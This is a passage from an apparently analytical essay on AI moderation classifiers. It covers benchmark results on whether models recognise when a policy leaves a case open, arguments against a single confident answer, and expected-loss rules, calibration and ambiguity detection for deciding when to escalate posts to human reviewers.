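| Threshold | One rule makes another stricter or more lenient | On children's pages, even a toy gun counts as a weapon |
| Override | One rule cancels another's usual effect | Educational content is allowed despite the ban on promotion |
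| Independent | Both rules matter, but neither affects the other | One rule bans promoting weapons and another bans insults |

Formally, a policy is a graph whose nodes are atomic rules and whose links are the relations between them. The rules whose conditions a post meets form a smaller graph. If this smaller graph entails a unique outcome, the case is decidable. If missing context could change the outcome, the case is underdetermined and gets no final label until someone supplies that context. Experts judged 918 of the benchmark's 2,166 image-and-text cases decidable and the other 1,248 underdetermined.

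In the relevant task, a model reads the policy and the case, then answers "decidable" or "underdetermined". The table shows the share of each kind of case that each of five models recognised, averaged over the three subjects, and each model's macro-F1.

| Model | Decidable cases recognised (%) | Underdetermined cases recognised (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 91 | 8 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 25 | 51.7 |
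| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 43 | 58.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 91 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53 | 78 | 64.5 |

Two human experts averaged 88.9 on a sample of the benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, had the best score of the ten models tested. Decidable and underdetermined cases were about equally common in this task, so random guessing would score about 50 and labeling every case decidable would score about 33. GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing. Gemini 3.1 labeled nearly every case decidable, whereas InternVL3.5-8B labeled most decidable cases underdetermined.

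The instructions may have contributed to the frontier models' low scores. They included a warning not to answer "underdetermined" just because some information could theoretically be missing. A model that follows this warning closely will give that answer less often, although InternVL3.5-8B received the same warning and still gave it too often.

Extra help made little difference to the models' scores. Giving them the list of atomic rules and relations changed scores by −3.8 to +5.5 points, and a prompt meant to guide their reasoning changed them by −4.4 to +2.2 points. But the published version of that prompt only adds two hints, to check whether the policy has several conditions and whether they interact, and it still asks for the answer first and a short reason after it. The prompt result is therefore weak evidence about a classifier that reasons at length before it answers.

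The researchers also report accuracy by whether the text alone, the image alone or the two together are enough to decide a case. On cases where none is enough, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and InternVL3.5-8B 55.3%, which the researchers take as a sign that frontier models force decisions. However, GPT-5.4 scored only 16.2% on cases where all three are enough, even though it recognised 81% of decidable cases in the main task. The appendix has separate prompts for text alone and image alone, so a model probably has to get all three judgements right to score on a case. The recognition rates in the table above are therefore better evidence that frontier models force decisions.

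### Missing facts and vague words

The underdetermined cases in RuleSafe-VL mostly lack facts. The researchers chose cases where the label depends on the audience (general or children) or the purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety). They removed cases from the benchmark when a policy statement had several incompatible interpretations and expert review couldn't settle on one.

The formal definition doesn't cover the pepper spray advert either. The weapons policy doesn't entail a unique outcome for it, so the case isn't decidable. It also isn't underdetermined in the benchmark's sense, because no missing context would settle the label. Models might be better or worse at noticing vagueness than at noticing missing facts, but this benchmark can't measure the difference.

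Supplying the missing fact doesn't guarantee a correct label. When the researchers told models the audience and purpose, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 67.1 on the final label, against 91.5 for the experts. Only 35.4% of cases were labelled correctly under every audience and purpose tested by Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model on this measure, against 84.2% for the experts. InternVL3.5-8B labelled 99.5% of the violations correctly but only 22.4% of the permitted posts, so it mostly ignored facts that should have excused a post.

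### The argument against a single confident answer

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, from March 2026, argues that a classifier can do harm by hiding the fact that a case was open. The paper uses "ambiguity" for vagueness as well. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some words, such as "harmful", have several legitimate meanings or no sharp boundary.
2. A language model that has to apply such a word usually settles on one reading.
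3. A single confident answer hides the other readings and the value judgement involved in choosing between them.
4. People need to see the other readings to discuss the rule, challenge decisions and improve the wording.
5. So a model should sometimes show that a case is open, or pass it to people, instead of settling it.

It can be hard to show that a word has several legitimate readings. The paper cites the experiment by He, Nadeem and colleagues, in which, for most conversations, models disagreed about whether a reply served "humanity's benefit". It treats this as a sign of reasonable moral disagreement. But some of that disagreement probably came from irrelevant conversations, and models can also disagree because one has misread something.

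A critic could also blame the operator for the single answer, since a system that accepts only "violates" or "does not violate" gives a model no way to express doubt. The paper largely supports this criticism, attributing the problem both to systems that demand a category and to training that penalises hedging. In RuleSafe-VL, frontier models seldom chose "underdetermined" even when they could, which suggests that changing the output format won't be enough.

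Another objection is that people decide what vague words mean all the time. The paper replies that a model applies its reading at a much larger scale, that users tend to treat its output as final, and that institutions such as courts have identifiable decision-makers, stated reasons and appeals. This reply is good if the alternative is a court, but weaker if it is a front-line moderator who spends a few seconds on a post and records no reason. A classifier with published guidance and an appeals process could be easier to challenge than that moderator. The point about scale still holds, because every advert on the site gets the same model's reading of "dangerous".

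The strongest objection to leaving a case undecided is that people need decisions. A seller wants to know whether the site allows pepper spray, and the site must either show or hide the advert while people discuss the question. According to the paper, models often have to choose one reading to be useful, and the choice is a problem only when it causes one of the harms the paper describes.

The paper's comparison with courts suggests a compromise. Courts sometimes postpone a question, and some judges decide only the dispute in front of them without settling the wider principle. A platform can't postpone a decision on an advert, but it can allow one pepper spray advert without deciding what "dangerous weapon" means in general. The classifier would return a label and record that the policy left the case open.

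The paper relies on examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how often single answers cause harm. But recording that a case was open takes little effort, and it gives the drafters a list of the cases their policy doesn't settle.

### When to escalate a post

An operator can use expected losses to decide when a classifier should pass a post to a human reviewer. Suppose the operator assigns a loss of 10 to a missed violation, 4 to a wrongful removal and 1 to a review. Assume for now that the reviewer always gives the right label. If *p* is the probability that the post violates the policy, allowing it has an expected loss of 10*p* and removing it has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*).

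Review has a lower expected loss than allowing the post when 10*p* > 1, so *p* must be above 0.10. It has a lower expected loss than removing the post when 4(1 − *p*) > 1, so *p* must be below 0.75. The classifier should therefore escalate when the probability of a violation is between 0.10 and 0.75.

| Probability of violation | Cost of allowing | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
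|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Remove |

Review reduces expected loss most when allowing and removing a post have the same expected loss. This happens at *p* = 4/14, or about 0.29, where either label has an expected loss of 2.86 and a review reduces it by 1.86. At 0.50, a review reduces it by only 1. An operator with too few reviewers should therefore start with posts near 0.29 rather than near 0.50. If the loss assigned to a review were more than 2.86, escalation would never be worthwhile.

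Bachar and colleagues tested a similar rule. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether a classifier's label was wrong, and assumed that a review costs about 64% as much as an error. For GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's moderation set, the rule reduced the total cost from $127 without review to $38, with 16% of labels escalated. Escalating based on GPT-4o-mini's highest label probability cost $138, more than no review, and sent 38% of labels to reviewers. The savings were less reliable on a set of short videos, where the rule cost slightly more than no review for two of the nine classifiers.

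These results also depend on whose harm is counted. Bachar and colleagues estimated the harm of an error from the customers a business would lose, which leaves out users whose posts are removed by mistake.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six general models overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the log-odds of a violation by a number chosen for each model. The best divisors ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A stated probability of 0.95 would become about 0.75 with the smallest divisor and 0.58 with the largest. Under the costs above, a post at 0.58 needs a reviewer, but the uncorrected 0.95 would have led to automatic removal.

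The correction doesn't change which posts a model is least certain about. If people reviewed the half of the posts with the lowest confidence, Gemma 2 9B's error rate would fall from 17.3% on all posts to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo 2 7B's would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was confident in many of its errors.

### What the probability means when the policy has no answer

For the rifle photo captioned "message me", a probability of 0.6 means that about 60% of users who post such photos are selling the rifle. Researchers could check this by contacting those users.

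No hidden fact would make the label on the pepper spray advert right or wrong. A probability of 0.6 might be the share of moderators who would remove the advert, the chance that the drafters would want it removed, or how often the model would return "violates", and these numbers could be very different. If nothing in the policy makes the advert a violation, it is also unclear what would count as a "missed violation".

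Better calibration doesn't solve this problem, because researchers calibrate probabilities against reference labels. If the labels for borderline adverts come from a majority vote, a well-calibrated probability predicts the vote.

An operator can make the rule meaningful again by defining *p* as the probability that the escalation team would remove the post. The arithmetic stays the same, although the team is making a new decision rather than finding an existing answer.

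The rule still undervalues these decisions because it includes only their benefit for a single post. Suppose *p* is 0.50 for every pepper spray advert, so each automatic removal has an expected cost of 2, and a meeting to settle the question would cost 200. The meeting isn't worthwhile for one advert, but it is if the site expects more than 100, because one line of guidance would settle them all. Finding a missing fact settles only one post, because learning that one user is selling a rifle doesn't reveal what the next user wants.

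Ordinary confidence scores don't distinguish ambiguity from lack of knowledge well. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models. They used clear factual questions and versions with key details removed, for which the right response was to ask for clarification. They rated how well each method ranked errors, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). The best score fell from 0.64 on clear questions alone to 0.45 when half the questions were ambiguous, and all 16 methods did worse. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a combination of several scores didn't separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge, but that adding a separate measure of ambiguity helped predict errors.

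### Disagreement across readings

An operator can have the classifier list the reasonable readings of a policy, apply each one and compare the labels, instead of relying on one probability. The two meanings of "promote" lead to different labels for the post praising the grandfather's rifle, so the classifier should escalate it. An advert for a pistol violates the policy under both meanings, so the ambiguity doesn't affect its label.

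Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* for looking only at a question's possible readings. In their method, a model lists possible clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, without answering the question. They reason that answers can mislead because a model that knows too little may give the same answer to questions with different meanings, and a model that is sensitive to wording may give different answers to questions with the same meaning.

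Their method detected ambiguous questions slightly better than methods that compare answers, and it used far less computation. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, was 63.3%, against 60.9% for methods that compare answers and 50% for guessing. Neither approach is reliable enough to decide which posts people should see.

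A moderator needs to see the label for each reading as well as the readings themselves, because several readings of a policy can lead to the same label. But the labels may agree only because the model's prior favours the same label on every reading. If the classifier records each reading with its label, an auditor can notice that the agreement is suspicious.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a simpler method proposed by Dave Willner, which resembles CoPE's comparison of two wordings. The classifier applies several paraphrases of the policy to each post, and if the labels differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. The method doesn't require a list of readings, but it can miss an ambiguity in the word "promote" if every paraphrase keeps that word.

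Vague words are harder because they don't have a short list of separate meanings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines a question that suits them better, which asks a person or a model to select every reasonable label. A rater who has to choose one label for the pepper spray advert might say "violates" whether or not the other label also seems reasonable, so allowing both labels would reveal doubt that a single choice can hide. The operator could then ask for the best argument for each label, to help separate real doubt from a habit of choosing both.

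### The costs of asking people

Most escalations may be unnecessary if undecided posts are rare. Suppose a policy leaves 200 of 10,000 posts undecided, and a classifier recognises decided and undecided posts as accurately as Claude Opus 4.6 did in RuleSafe-VL. It would escalate 86 of the 200 undecided posts and 2,254 of the other 9,800, so the policy would already settle about 96% of the escalated posts. Ordinary posts are probably easier than the benchmark's cases, so the real share should be lower. An operator can limit reviewers' work by having them check a sample of the escalated posts and by adding rules for questions that recur.

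Delay adds to the loss from each review. If it raises that loss from 1 to 2 units, the range for escalation narrows to between 0.20 and 0.50. The operator must also choose whether a post stays visible while it awaits review. Leaving a threat up for two days may defeat the purpose of removing it, and hiding a news report for two days may do nearly as much harm as deleting it.

Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. If a reviewer gives the wrong label 10% of the time, the expected cost of a review rises from 1 to 1.4 + 0.6*p*, and the range of *p* that justifies escalation shrinks to about 0.15 to 0.57. Adding reviewers can also change the label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that the majority label of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer's.

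When a rule is vague, a randomly chosen reviewer may only replace the model's prior with a personal opinion, so the post should go to someone with the authority to settle the question and record the answer. When a fact is missing, review helps only if the reviewer can obtain it. A reviewer who can ask the user about the rifle photo may be able to settle the label, but one who sees only the photo and caption has no more information than the classifier.
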